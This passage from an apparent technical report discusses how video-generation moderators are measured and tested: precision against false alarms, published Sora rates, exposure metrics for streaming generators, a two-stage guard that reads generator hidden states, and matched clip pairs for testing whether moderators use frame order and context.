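Better recall would hardly improve precision. A moderator that caught every unsafe clip in the million would still have a precision of 25 percent. Reducing the false positive rate from 3 to 1 percent would raise precision to 49 percent.

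A moderator with low precision can still be worth using. In the example, it reduces the unsafe share from 1 percent of all clips to 0.05 percent of those it releases. A service might accept three wrong blocks for each right one if the unsafe clips were sexual videos of real people, but probably not if they were mildly gory horror scenes.

The unsafe share on a real video service is hard to know, but a social network gives a rough comparison. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), human annotators judged 27 of 1,000 random posts unsafe, or 2.7 percent. For a video service with the same unsafe share, the recall and false positive rate used before would give a precision of 47 percent. But most Bluesky posts are not generated video, and people may ask a generator for things they would never post.

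Bluesky's own moderation, by contrast, raised no false alarms in the sample but missed most of the unsafe posts. It had labelled six of the 27, a recall of 22 percent. Its precision was 100 percent, but this figure is based on only six posts.

An effective prompt filter also lowers the precision of the check that follows it. If the filter stopped four-fifths of the unsafe requests in the example, 2,000 unsafe clips would reach the output check. It would block 1,900 of them and still wrongly block 29,700 harmless clips, for a precision of 6 percent. Precision would fall because fewer unsafe clips reached the output check, not because the check had become worse at judging any particular clip.

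### What OpenAI published

OpenAI reported these rates for Sora 2, including the 3 percent used in the example:

| Category | Recall (%) | Harmless clips blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 99.70 | 5.40 |
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.04 | 3.80 |
| Violence and gore | 95.10 | 3.00 |
| Sexual content using a person's likeness | 98.40 | 2.40 |
| Prohibited political persuasion | 95.52 | 1.33 |
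| Extremism and hate | 96.82 | 0.89 |

Categories with higher recall don't always have more false alarms. The check for sexual content did better on both measures when the video used someone's likeness. OpenAI may have had stronger evidence in those cases, such as an uploaded face, but the system card doesn't give the reason.

These rates don't describe ordinary use, because testers wrote the prompts to elicit prohibited content. The harmless clips in such a set are likely to include many that are close to prohibited, such as a fight without blood. A moderator will probably block a larger share of these than of users' holiday scenes and product advertisements, so 3 percent may be too high for ordinary use.

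The rates also leave out harmless requests that Sora 2 refused before generating anything, because they cover only the check on finished clips. These refusals are false alarms too, and to a film-maker they are much the same as a blocked clip.

For the first Sora, OpenAI reported an "accuracy" of 97.59 percent on nudity and suggestive content. The figure is the share of about 200 rule-breaking samples that the safeguards stopped, so it measures recall, and a moderator that blocked every video would score 100 percent.

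OpenAI reported 98.23 percent recall and 88.80 percent precision for a filter against deceptive election content, so about one in nine of its blocks was wrong. The false positive rate depends on how many of the roughly 500 synthetic test prompts were deceptive, which the system card doesn't include. If half were deceptive, the filter blocked about 12 percent of the harmless prompts, and if a tenth were, about 1.4 percent.

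If 1 percent of requests in actual use were deceptive, a filter with a 12 percent false positive rate would have a precision of about 7 percent rather than 89 percent.

### Harmless material that looks unsafe

A single moderator's false positive rate can vary widely with the harmless examples used to test it. *PGuard* (2026) describes a safety filter for chat models and tests several versions of it. On ordinary harmless text queries, the versions wrongly blocked 3.7 to 5.1 percent on average. On XSTest and OR-Bench, two collections of harmless prompts that sound unsafe, they blocked 6.1 to 15.4 percent. On ordinary queries that mixed text with other media, they blocked at most 0.6 percent.

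The gap was larger for the prompt filter that Cao, Ding and colleagues tested. It blocked none of the everyday prompts but blocked 20.8 percent of the 130 requests for ordinary footage in risky settings, such as the boxing match. The generator produced apparently harmful footage in nearly a quarter of those cases, so a block could sometimes have prevented a harmful video, though for the wrong reason.

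Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *MULTI2AV-SAFETY*, used an even harder set of 428 image and text pairs from an existing collection. The image or the text may look unsafe alone, but together they are harmless. The six safety models they tested wrongly flagged between 42.5 and 78.3 percent of the pairs. PerceptGuard, the team's own model, had the lowest rate.

None of the 428 pairs was a video, so these rates can't be used to estimate a video moderator's false positive rate. But they make it doubtful that a model will understand a harmless context just because it receives the picture and the words together.

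The same team tested three of the models on 550 easier examples, which it made by removing the harmful parts from attack requests. PerceptGuard wrongly flagged 8.55 percent of these, compared with 42.5 percent of the harder pairs. For Qwen3-Omni, a general model, the rates were 10.2 and 65.0 percent.

Seventy-five of the easier examples combined text with video. The three models wrongly flagged 12, 15 and 18 of them, or 16 to 24 percent. These examples are the closest to video moderation, but the models were judging material that a user might upload with a request, not the clip a generator would make from it.

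### Why more context is not enough

A moderator that compares frames can recognise more harm and still block far too many harmless clips. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, UGCG-Guard had a recall of 93.0 percent on continuous takes, the highest of the seven existing detectors, but its F1 was only 64.2 percent. Those two figures determine the precision:

**precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1)**

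This gives a precision of 0.6415 × 0.9301 / (1.8602 − 0.6415), or about 49 percent. Blocking every clip would have given 43 percent, the share of unsafe clips in its test.

The false positive rate can also be calculated from the published accuracy. The next table shows the results for four of the detectors on continuous takes.

| Detector | Input | Recall (%) | Harmless clips blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
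| MHSC | Single frames | 4.8 | 2 |
| Q16 | Single frames | 21.0 | 13 |
| Qwen-VL | Video | 83.3 | 18 |
| UGCG-Guard | Video | 93.0 | 73 |

UGCG-Guard caught 10 percentage points more of the unsafe clips than Qwen-VL but blocked four times the share of harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues found that UGCG-Guard often misidentified people and objects and missed the relations between them. Even when a single frame contained all the evidence, it blocked about 59 percent of harmless clips, so the difficulty of continuous takes explains only part of its over-blocking.

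Context alone doesn't cause the false alarms. VSG-Safe also connects evidence across frames, and it blocked less than 2 percent of the harmless continuous takes. Higher recall doesn't necessarily lead to more false alarms either. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, PerceptGuard caught 86.1 percent of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 8.55 percent of the easier harmless ones, while GuardReasoner-Omni caught 71.5 percent and wrongly flagged 24.0 percent.

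A model that judges a video repeatedly accumulates errors, much as a frame classifier does. *PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models could warn of accidents in videos before they happened. Each model judged three-second windows starting 0.3 seconds apart. A 30-second video therefore gives a model 91 chances to raise a false alarm, but neighboring windows overlap so much that errors in them will often occur together.

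Models that noticed more of the dangers also warned about most of the 259 safe videos, and the detection and false alarm rates had a correlation of 0.64. The models did better in homes, where dangers tend to look unusual, than on roads, where normal traffic looks much like the moments before a crash.

Warning of accidents is harder than moderation in one respect, because the model has to act before the harm is visible. But Zhao and colleagues suspect that the models react to the amount of activity in a scene without working out whether it will hurt anyone. A moderation model with the same weakness would block a stage fight as well as a real one, however many frames it received.

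### Which causes have separate measurements

A service that wants fewer false alarms needs to know what causes them. The evidence is uneven:

| Cause | Source of the evidence | Separate rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn or animated children taken for real ones | OpenAI, uploaded images | 30.8% |
| Real adults taken for children | OpenAI, uploaded images | 2.6% |
| Ordinary requests in risky settings | Cao, Ding and colleagues, prompt filter | 20.8% |
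| Fiction | Jiang and colleagues, image and text pairs | None |
| Medical material | OpenAI, testers' observations | None |
| News material | – | None |
| Blended frames | – | None |

The three causes that have their own rates all concern uploads or requests, not finished clips. The 20.8 percent figure also combines boxing, slaughterhouses and life drawing, so it doesn't show whether blood or nudity triggered the filter more often.

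The 428 pairs that Jiang and colleagues used include fictional scenes, but the team didn't count those scenes separately. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* looks closely at 50 posts that Bluesky had labelled but annotators considered safe. They include film stills flagged as graphic and body art that resembled self-harm. These examples confirm that moderators make such mistakes with still images, but not how often.

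The published evidence on medical material concerns harmful content that safeguards missed. OpenAI's testers found that prompts with medical situations or science fiction and fantasy settings weakened the first Sora's safeguards against sexual content until the company added more protections. Those protections could easily also block some genuine medical training films and fantasy scenes, but Sora's system card gives no false positive rate for either.

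A test can measure over-blocking of news only if its policy specifies which war footage is acceptable. The policy Nahin and colleagues gave their moderator lists "war scenes" as harmful content, next to terrorism, so blocking a news report from a war zone can count as a correct decision.

An overall false positive rate doesn't show how many false alarms blended frames cause. Suppose one harmless clip in 20 contains a dissolve, and the moderator blocks a fifth of those clips because of it. Dissolves would then account for one percentage point of the false positive rate. If the total rate were 3 percent, handling dissolves better could remove a third of the false alarms. But the total could also be 3 percent without dissolves causing any blocks, in which case handling them better wouldn't reduce false alarms.

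## Judging a video while it is still being generated

The moderators described so far can wait for a finished clip. A streaming generator shows viewers each part of a video while it works on the next, so its moderator has to judge each part before the rest exists. If a stream opens with someone raising a kitchen knife, the moderator can't check whether the next shot shows them cutting a squash or threatening a neighbour, because the generator hasn't made that shot yet.

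Companies build such generators so that viewers can steer what they watch. Runway's *How Real-Time Video Generation Is Changing Online Interaction* (2026) describes models that generate each frame live, in response to what the user says and does. Runway presented one such system, GWM Worlds 2, as a research preview in September 2026. The user types actions such as a sword slash or a flood, and the video continues at 24 frames per second. According to Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026), sessions have no preset length, so there may be no complete clip to check until the user leaves.

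Some safety plans still assume that the video is finished before it is checked. *SANA-Streaming* (2026), which presents a real-time video editor, suggests checking frames from the beginning, middle and end of each video before returning it. A service that did this would have to hold back the whole video, so the viewer would lose the benefit of streaming.

One compromise is a short delay, such as showing everything three seconds late so that the moderator can see three seconds ahead of the viewer. This suits a stream that people only watch, but in a conversation with an animated character it would add three seconds to every reply. The check also needs its own computing power. Runway's *Research Papers* page gives 37 milliseconds of model time per frame for its conversational characters, and at 24 frames per second a new frame is due every 42 milliseconds. If the check and the generator had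 to run one after the other, the check would have only about five milliseconds per frame.

### Exposure

Recall counts an unsafe video as caught even if the moderator stops it just before the last frame. A better measure for streams is exposure, the number of harmful frames a viewer sees before the stream stops. Cao, Ding and colleagues define it for a generator that releases video in chunks, or short runs of frames. If j is the first harmful chunk, k is the chunk at which the moderator stops the stream, and h(t) is the number of harmful frames in chunk t, then

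**exposure = h(j) + h(j + 1) + … + h(k − 1)**

The moderator withholds chunk k, so its frames don't count. If the moderator stops the stream at or before the first harmful chunk, exposure is zero.

The generator in the main tests makes 81 frames in seven chunks, nine in the first and 12 in each of the others. Suppose the last eight frames of chunk 4 and all of the remaining three chunks are harmful. A moderator that stops the stream at chunk 6 leaves an exposure of 8 + 12 = 20 frames, or 1.25 seconds at 16 frames per second. Without a moderator, the viewer sees all 44 harmful frames.

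Exposure needs to be reported with the share of harmless streams interrupted, because a moderator that stopped every stream at the first chunk would have zero exposure but be useless. Exposure also counts all harmful frames equally, although half a second of an execution is worse than half a second of mild gore.

### Runway's live check

In September 2026, McDowell described a system that Runway had designed and tested for its coming real-time models. The system first checks the request, which it must do quickly because the user is waiting. Once the stream starts, the system sends frames to CoPE-B, a moderation model from the company Zentropi, and halts the stream if the model finds prohibited content. CoPE-B uses only 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters at a time, which keeps it fast. A review takes less than half a second on average.

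At 24 frames per second, half a second is 12 frames. The exposure also depends on how often the service sends a frame for review. If it sends one every s seconds and each review takes L seconds, harm that begins at a random moment and stays visible will be on screen for an average of

**s/2 + L**

seconds, and for at most s + L. If both are half a second, the average is 0.75 seconds, or 18 frames. McDowell doesn't give the interval between reviewed frames, and some reviews will take longer than the average. In Runway's tests, the request check stopped the most problematic content, but borderline requests sometimes produced glimpses of nudity before the stream halted.

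Runway checks the full video again before the user can download or share it, because the context may change the verdict. By then the user has already watched the stream, so the check comes too late to protect them from shocking gore. It still prevents most of the harm from a video that threatens a neighbour, since the neighbour hasn't seen it, though the user could record the screen and share that instead.

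### A two-stage guard

A service could run a capable video model on every chunk, but this takes a lot of computation. Cao, Ding and colleagues tested a method that takes less computation and uses information from inside the generator.

The generator starts each chunk as random noise and removes the noise in four steps. This produces a latent, a compressed version of the chunk, which a decoder turns into frames. During the last step, a small network scores the chunk using the generator's hidden states, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to the latent. Scoring takes only 1.8 milliseconds because the generator has already computed these numbers, and it happens before the chunk is decoded into frames.

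If the score is below a threshold, the service releases the chunk. Otherwise it decodes the chunk, holds it back and sends its frames to a vision-language model. The stream stops only if that model also finds harm. If the model clears the chunk, the viewer sees it after a delay of about a third of a second.

The team shows how to set the threshold using harmless streams. They record the highest score in each of n streams and sort these scores from lowest to highest. To keep the share of harmless streams that cross the threshold to α, they choose the score in position

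**⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉**

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 streams and an α of 5 percent, the threshold is the 95th score. A new harmless stream of the same kind then has at most a 5 percent chance of crossing it.

This guarantee holds on average over many sets of calibration streams, so a single small set can miss the target. In one test with 112 calibration streams and a target of 1 percent, 3.5 percent of new harmless streams crossed the threshold. The video model cleared all of them, so none were cut off.

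Crossing the threshold triggers only one call to the video model, so the service can set the threshold low. For the main comparison, the team allowed the video model to read an average of about five frames per harmless video, which is less than half a chunk.

### How much harm each method let through

The next table gives the average exposure, out of 81 frames, for 374 videos from unsafe prompts, and the number of frames each method scored in an average harmless video. The small network reads hidden states, which doesn't count as scoring frames.

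| Method | Exposure (frames) | Frames scored per harmless video |
|---|---|---|
| No moderation | 46.25 | 0 |
| Video model on random chunks | 37.20 | 4.8 |
| Image moderator, 16 frames per second | 9.36 | 80.3 |
| Small network alone | 6.61 | 0 |
| Two-stage guard | 2.35 | 5.3 |
| Video model on every chunk | 0.91 | 80.1 |

The two-stage guard let through 1.44 more harmful frames than running the video model on every chunk, but it scored only a fifteenth as many frames of harmless video. Choosing chunks at random with a similar budget hardly helped, so the small network was good at picking the chunks that needed further checking. The reduction was much smaller on videos from unsafe prompts, where the guard scored 21.7 frames and the video model scored 32.6. The guard is therefore most useful for a service whose users mostly make harmless videos.

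The average exposure of 2.35 frames combines very different cases. In 81 percent of the videos, viewers would have seen no harmful frames, partly because 22 percent of all the videos contained none. In the other 19 percent, they would have seen about 12 harmful frames, or three-quarters of a second.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the image moderator because the team assumed that it checked each chunk after release, while the video model held chunks back until it had checked them. Holding chunks back would have lowered the image moderator's exposure from 9.36 to 7.27 frames, still about three times that of the two-stage guard.

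Because the video model had helped label the harmful frames, the team also asked 50 people to label chunks, including every chunk of 70 complete videos. By these labels, exposure on the 70 videos was 48.6 frames without moderation, 3.1 with the two-stage guard and 1.2 with the video model on every chunk. The team also relabelled the main test videos with SafeWatch, adjusted to flag harmless chunks as often as the original labels did. By SafeWatch's labels, exposure was 61.29 frames without moderation and 9.85 with the guard. The guard's large advantage over no moderation is well supported, but the figure of 2.35 depends heavily on who or what does the labelling.

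The guard also reduced exposure on longer videos and on another generator. In 249-frame videos, exposure fell from 134.01 to 8.78 frames, or to 3.76 when the video model could process about 20 frames per harmless video. On LongLive, a separate streaming system, the guard cut exposure from 50.99 to 2.40 frames without retraining. But both generators build on the same underlying video model, so the guard might not transfer to a generator built on a different one.

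The generator took 1.87 seconds to make a chunk that plays for 0.75 seconds, so a 0.32-second check added little to the wait. If the generator kept up with playback, the same check would take about 43% of each chunk's playing time.

### Harm that builds across chunks

Harmful sequences of actions were the hardest category for the guard. When the prompt asked for such a sequence from the start, the guard left 3.89 of 15.69 harmful frames, or a quarter. It left 4.39 of 59.13 frames of disturbing imagery, or about 7%. The group of action prompts had only 36 videos.

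The weakness is mainly in the first stage. For harmful actions, the small network's score tends to cross the threshold later, so the video model runs too late. Across all action prompts, exposure was 3.27 frames with the usual budget. When the video model could read 20 frames per harmless video, exposure fell to 0.82 frames, lower than the 1.11 for harm visible in single frames.

Making the first stage sensitive to frame order didn't help, probably because the chunks are so short. Versions of the small network that used frame order left 3.17 to 4.36 harmful frames, compared with 2.22 to 3.62 for versions that ignored it. A service could therefore use the simpler network, which ignores order, without losing protection.

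The second stage matters more. When the team replaced the video model with an image moderator, exposure rose from 2.35 to 8.26 frames. The video model reads the chunk as a sequence, which probably explains part of this difference, although the two detectors differ in other ways.

Even the video model receives only one chunk at a time. If a person raises a knife in one chunk and someone recoils three chunks later, the model can't compare the two. The small network might detect a connection, because the generator's hidden states carry information from earlier chunks. But the video model could then clear the flagged chunk because it shows only someone recoiling. The automatic labels also cover one chunk at a time, so the exposure figures may leave out harm that appears only across several chunks. An obvious test would be to give the video model a few frames from earlier chunks.

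### What a request filter can and can't do

The guard was unnecessary for the 374 unsafe prompts, because the request filter described earlier blocked 366 of them and left zero exposure, taking only 0.04 seconds per request. A service that receives only openly harmful requests would do better with this filter than with any of the methods in the table.

The filter can't catch harm that nobody requested, so a guard that checks the video as it is generated is still needed. The automatic labeller flagged 23.8 percent of videos from ordinary requests in risky settings, compared with 2.7 percent for everyday prompts, though it could mistake a normal boxing match for violence.

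The guard helped less with these requests than in the main test, reducing exposure from 9.68 to 4.21 frames. The team had trained its small network on videos from openly harmful prompts. They then retrained it on requests that don't name a harm and tested it on others of the same kind. Exposure fell from 3.89 to 2.73 frames, compared with 2.03 when the video model ran on every chunk.

Interactive video is even harder to judge because the user can change the prompt after the stream has started. The team switched the prompt during the second or third chunk of 360 videos. After switches to an unsafe prompt, the guard reduced exposure only from 10.93 to 6.63 frames, while running the video model on every chunk reduced it to 1.48. The generator still had the harmless opening in its memory, so its hidden states changed more slowly than the picture.

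A service can also filter each new instruction, but the filter may have to account for what is on screen. "Pick it up and walk towards her" is harmless if "it" is a bunch of flowers but may be a threat if "it" is a knife.

### Reading other generators from the inside

Other researchers have used a generator's internal states to detect harm early, but what "early" means depends on the generator. Many video models produce all the frames of a clip together, starting from noise and gradually making them clearer. A detector that reads such a model halfway through generation has a rough version of the whole clip, including the ending. In a streaming generator, a detector has no information about later chunks because the generator hasn't started them.

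Pang, Xiong and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Unsafe Video Generation* (2025), worked with models that make the whole clip at once. They trained a separate detector for each of 50 noise-removal steps and stopped the generator if enough of the early detectors found harm. Using the first three steps, the method classified 84 to 91 percent of videos correctly, depending on the generator. Using the first 20 steps and requiring 60 percent of the detectors to agree, it classified 91 to 99 percent correctly. Stopping early saves computation and protects the viewer, who hasn't seen any of the clip yet.

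In *Latent Space Probing for Adult Content Detection in Video Generative Models*, Khatri and Prabhu (2026) placed a small classifier just before the decoder of CogVideoX, an open video generator. The classifier detected adult content with an F1 of 97.29 percent and took about five milliseconds per clip. But the training and test clips were real videos from adult websites and YouTube, converted into the generator's latents. A pornographic film is much easier to tell from a cookery programme than from a life drawing class, and the classifier may do worse on latents produced during generation.

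Similar detectors exist for still images. *FlowGuard* (2026) and *InGuard* (2026) stop an image generator partway if its unfinished output looks unsafe. This can work because the first steps determine much of the picture. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) notes that the image keeps many of its early features even if the prompt changes later.

A more ambitious approach changes the hidden states so that the video continues without the harm. *Pulling The REINS* (2026) proposes this for video generators, using a safety classifier only once, to learn what to change. Cao, Ding and colleagues tried a version of it in their streaming generator. After they adjusted the hidden states and regenerated the flagged chunk, the small network's score fell below the threshold in 88.3 percent of cases, but exposure fell only from 46.25 to 40.74 frames. The adjustment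 had mostly lowered the score without removing the harm from the video. When they also switched to a safe prompt, exposure fell to 36.03 frames, still far worse than stopping the stream.

### Can a halt be undone?

Suppose the moderator halts the stream at the raised knife, and the next shot would have shown the cook splitting a squash. The halt was a false alarm, but the shot that would have shown this was never generated.

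The service could instead hold the stream while the generator continues out of sight. If the next two chunks show the squash, the service releases everything it held back, and the viewer has only had to wait. If they show an attack, the service ends the stream, and the viewer has seen nothing more since the hold began. Holding back harmless frames by mistake is safer than showing harmful ones, which the viewer can't unsee.

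Research on other kinds of data supports provisional decisions. *Early and Revocable Time Series Classification* (Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues, 2021) studied systems that classify a series of measurements before it is complete. Letting a system revise its early decisions improved the results significantly, and including a penalty for each revision generally improved them further. For video, the drawback of a revision is a pause in the middle of a scene, so a moderator shouldn't hold the stream for every slight doubt.

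A service might also be able to resume a stream after halting it. Cao, Ding and colleagues found that a halted stream exactly matched the beginning of the full stream generated from the same random starting numbers. A service that saved those numbers could later generate the rest of the stream as it would have been, for instance after a successful complaint. It would need the same type of graphics card, because tiny rounding differences between types grow large within two chunks.

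Neither method works well when the user is steering, because the ending depends on instructions the user hasn't given yet, and the user needs to see the scene to steer it. The service has to decide based on the beginning of the scene and what the user has requested so far. Sometimes the request is enough to decide. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026) gives the example of an opening frame with hands next to a knife, which leads to a harmless video if the prompt is about chopping vegetables and a harmful one if it is about self-harm.

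A moderator can try to predict what comes next in a video. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on text from chatbots. A moderator that judges each word as it appears may block "how to overdose" in an answer about preventing overdoses. In *FreoStream*, when the moderator flags a word, a second stage predicts how the answer will continue and judges the whole answer. The service blocks the answer only if both stages find it unsafe. This reduced the average rate of wrongful refusals on harmless requests about sensitive subjects from 28.7 to 7.2 percent. Attacks succeeded about as often as before (12.5 percent of the time, up from 12.0).

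Predicting the rest of a video may be harder, and a wrong prediction could let a real attack through. A larger moderator without the prediction stage also had a wrongful refusal rate of only 11.4 percent, so part of the improvement might come from a better model.

It is unclear how often a suspicious scene would prove harmless if the moderator waited. In tests by Cao, Ding and colleagues, about 80 percent of the videos that turned harmful stayed harmful in every later chunk, which suggests that waiting would seldom help. But nearly all of the prompts for those videos asked for harmful content, and each chunk was labeled without the context of the story. A test of provisional halts would need harmless videos with alarming openings, such as the cooking lesson, and would have to measure how long viewers waited and how many streams the moderator restored.

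## How to test a moderator that uses context

A company that buys a moderator for streams or finished clips may have little information beyond the vendor's claim that it understands context and a single accuracy figure. The figure can't show that it does, because a classifier that scores one frame at a time will also do well if most of the unsafe clips in the vendor's test contain a frame that looks unsafe on its own.

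Only 74 of the 374 unsafe prompts in the main streaming test by Cao, Ding and colleagues were for a harmful sequence of actions. The other 300 were for pornography, violence or disturbing imagery. A moderator that stopped every video from those 300 prompts and none from the 74 would still have stopped 80 percent of the total.

Results on two older datasets show how much the choice of test matters. Chen, Pinto and colleagues ran LlamaGuard3V-11B, a safety model for still images, on sampled frames and flagged a video if the model flagged any of them. On LSPD, a dataset for detecting pornography, this method scored 89.7 percent, compared with 73.9 percent for GPT-4o and 93.8 percent for SafeWatch. On UCF-Crime, a collection of crime footage, it scored 14.6 percent, compared with 96.4 percent for SafeWatch. The models had different training, so the crime result doesn't prove that SafeWatch scored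 higher because it used context across time. But a buyer who saw only the LSPD result might conclude that checking stills was nearly as good as checking video.

### What SafeWatch-Bench contains

SafeWatch also introduces SafeWatch-Bench, which it describes as a collection of more than two million videos. It covers sexual content, harassment, violence, misinformation, illegal activities and extremism, divided into more than 30 subcategories. The real videos come from social media, adult websites and older datasets. The generated ones come from models such as CogVideoX and all last less than ten seconds. SafeWatch reports using GPT-4o to compare the generated videos with their prompts and discarding the 57.3 percent that didn't match well enough.

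Human review covered only about 200,000 of the two million videos. Several vision-language models first proposed and debated a label for each event in a video, and a stronger model decided when they had reached agreement. Reviewers then looked at some videos from each batch of 64 and accepted or rejected the whole batch, so an accepted batch can still contain wrong labels that no reviewer saw. They rejected 448 of 3,247 batches the first time and discarded 106 after a second rejection.

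The team set aside 1,420 of the checked videos for testing, 830 real and 590 generated, and kept the other 199,604 for training. The collection includes harmless videos that a strict moderator might block, such as people dancing in light clothing. These are useful for measuring false alarms, but the team took many of them from platforms such as YouTube and TikTok and assumed they were safe because those platforms moderate their content. However, 404 Media found accounts on TikTok and elsewhere that were devoted to videos of women being strangled.

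Nahin and colleagues reviewed randomly chosen training videos and found several wrong labels. One video with unverified medical claims was labeled "safe", and another was labeled "sexual content" although it showed nothing sexual. They don't report an error rate.

Their filter later removed 79.7 percent of the violence videos and 57.2 percent of the safe ones. These are not error rates either, because the filter dropped any video that seemed to make their model worse, and the team acknowledges that this may include correctly labelled videos. Two graduate students then labelled 100 of the remaining videos and agreed with the original labels almost as well as they agreed with each other. Without the same check on unfiltered videos, we cannot tell how noisy the labels in the original collection were.

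There is indirect evidence that the noise matters. SafeLens averaged 76.7 percent after training on the filtered videos and about 73 percent after training on a random selection of the same size and mix.

Errors in the training data don't necessarily mean that the 1,420 test videos have errors too. Nahin and colleagues assumed that the labels of the real test videos were correct and used those videos to decide which training videos to keep, so their filter can't reveal errors in the test labels. If 5 percent of a test's labels were wrong, a perfect moderator would score only 95 percent, and a gap of two or three points between good moderators might not reflect a real difference in accuracy.

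SafeWatch-Bench is also a poor measure of whether a moderator uses time. Its annotations give the start, end and label of each event, but not whether one frame is enough to recognise the harm. SafeWatch gets its results from one frame per event, so a model can do well on the benchmark with almost no information about movement within an event.

### Pairs of clips that differ in one respect

A more informative test uses matched pairs of clips that differ in only one way. The tester checks whether the moderator's verdict changes when, and only when, it should.

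| Pair | Right verdicts | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful action in order, and the same frames reversed | Block, then release | Same verdict on both: the moderator doesn't make enough use of order |
| Two harmless shots shown separately, and joined by a dissolve | Release all | Only the dissolve blocked: it misreads blended frames |
| A threat in a continuous take, and the same take interrupted | Block both | Only the interrupted take released: it loses earlier evidence |
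| One shot in a harmless story, and in a harmful one | Release, then block | Same verdict on both: it judges the shot without the story |

Cao, Guo and colleagues have tested the order pair on people and on a model. The other three pairs are a proposed design, not an established benchmark.

**Order pairs** need human verdicts on both clips, because some clips are still harmful when shuffled. For 35 of the 61 clips in the human study described earlier, most viewers blocked the ordered version and allowed the shuffled one. Only those 35 would make good order pairs. For the other 26, a moderator that gave both versions the same verdict might be right.

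A moderator could also pass an order test for the wrong reason, by releasing any clip that flickers. To rule this out, the tester can add clips of visible gore, both intact and shuffled, since the moderator should block both. Reversed clips don't flicker, but a moderator might learn to treat odd-looking movement as safe. The tester can therefore film some harmless actions, such as a person climbing back over a railing, and reverse them to make the harmful version.

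Partial shuffles help show how much frame order a model needs. Cao, Guo and colleagues split eight frames into four adjacent pairs and shuffled the pairs but not the frames within them. Their automatic judge labelled 71.9 percent of these clips harmful, compared with 87.5 percent in the correct order and 60.9 percent after a full shuffle.

**Dissolve pairs** should include a version that joins the same shots with a cut. If the moderator blocks the dissolve but allows the cut, the blended frames are the likely cause. If it blocks both, the combination of the two shots may be the problem. The tester should also vary where the dissolve falls. A moderator that inspects every twelfth frame will miss a six-frame dissolve about half the time, so a single clip could pass by luck.

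A moderator could also pass these pairs by ignoring every transition. The test therefore needs some clips that the moderator should block because a harmful image appears briefly in the middle of a dissolve.

**Interruption pairs** can present the scene with the knife and the person recoiling in two versions, one as a continuous take and one with a few seconds of sunflowers inserted before the recoil. Zhang and colleagues compared accuracy on continuous and interrupted takes, but group averages don't show whether a moderator changed its verdict on the same scene. Longer interruptions would show how long the moderator can retain the earlier evidence.

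The added footage also makes the clip longer. If a moderator samples eight frames per clip and the sunflowers double the length, only about four frames will show the threat. A third version should therefore put the sunflowers after the recoil instead of before it. If the moderator blocks that version but releases the interrupted one, the gap is the likely cause. If it releases both, it may have too few frames of the threat.

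Story pairs can place the same two-second shot of a raised knife in a cooking lesson and in a threat to a neighbour. The shot must match frame for frame. Other clips should keep the cooking lesson but change the shot, for instance to a stabbing in the same kitchen. Otherwise a moderator could pass by treating every kitchen as safe.

The tester also has to state the policy, because two services with different rules could correctly reach different verdicts on whether to release a video of a rehearsal with a realistic wound.

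A moderator gets credit for a pair only if every verdict in it is right. Random guessing would get a quarter of the two-clip pairs right. Results for each type of pair should be reported separately, because a moderator that blocks everything gets every interruption pair right, and one that releases everything gets every dissolve pair right.

### A worked pair

The next table gives invented scores for the video of someone climbing out over a bridge railing and for the same video reversed, which shows them climbing back. A correct moderator scores the first above the threshold of 0.45 and the second at or below it.

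| What the tester runs | Climbing out | Climbing back | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle frame only | 0.30 | 0.30 | Releases both |
| All frames, any-frame rule | 0.40 | 0.40 | Releases both |
| Video moderator, shuffled frames | 0.55 | 0.55 | Blocks both |
| Video moderator, correct order | 0.80 | 0.20 | Both right |

The three baselines each get one clip of each pair right and the other wrong, so their accuracy is 50 percent by clip but zero by pair. Both videos contain the same frames, so their shuffled versions can be identical, in which case the moderator has to give them the same score.

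Suppose the moderator had instead scored the ordered clips 0.80 and 0.60. It would have blocked both and failed the pair, even though the order affected its scores. A threshold of 0.70 would separate these two clips but might release other unsafe ones. The tester should therefore record scores as well as verdicts, to tell whether a different threshold might be enough or the moderator can't distinguish the clips and needs a different model.

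### Three baselines

The baselines in the example are useful for any test of order:

1. The moderator receives a single frame.
2. It scores every frame separately, and the any-frame rule gives the verdict.
3. It receives the same frames as usual, but shuffled.

The measure of how much the moderator gains from order is the margin over the best of these:

**margin = score in the correct order − highest baseline score**

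Here "score" means the percentage of clips or pairs that the moderator gets right. If it scores 90 percent on clips with their frames in the correct order and 88 percent on the same clips with their frames shuffled, at most two points come from order. When one clip in a pair is the exact reverse of the other, a baseline that rates both clips the same can never get the pair right, so the moderator's margin over that baseline equals its score. The baselines matter more for ordinary clips and for pairs that use different footage.

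For story pairs, a high baseline points to a flaw in the test. If every threat takes place in a dark alley and every harmless scene in a bright kitchen, a single frame may separate them. The tester can also run the moderator on the transcript alone. A voice that names the neighbour and says she is next reveals the threat without any pictures, so a moderator that passes such pairs may be using only the sound.

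Each baseline needs its own threshold, chosen to give the same false positive rate on the same harmless clips. A shared threshold could make a baseline look bad only because its scores are generally lower. The question also has to suit the input. A model that receives one image should be asked whether the image shows a harmful act, not whether it shows harm that appears only in a sequence.

The software must renumber the frames after shuffling them. Some models, such as Molmo2, rely heavily on position numbers, so a shuffle that leaves each frame's original number or timestamp attached may hardly affect their output. The tester would then wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use order.

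The baselines should use the same model as the moderator. Chen, Pinto and colleagues compared SafeWatch with moderators that follow the any-frame rule, but these were other companies' and researchers' models with different training. SafeWatch's lead over them therefore reflects both better training and access to the whole video. Running SafeWatch itself on one frame at a time would separate the two effects.

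A change in score after shuffling doesn't show that a moderator makes better decisions. Cao, Ding and colleagues trained the small network in their streaming guard to give harmful chunks a higher score in the correct order than in a random one. It did so 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 39.8 percent for a version without that training. But when they shuffled the frames in every chunk, average exposure rose only from 2.35 to 2.49 frames, so the guard gained almost nothing from the network's sensitivity to order.

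### Who decides what is harmful

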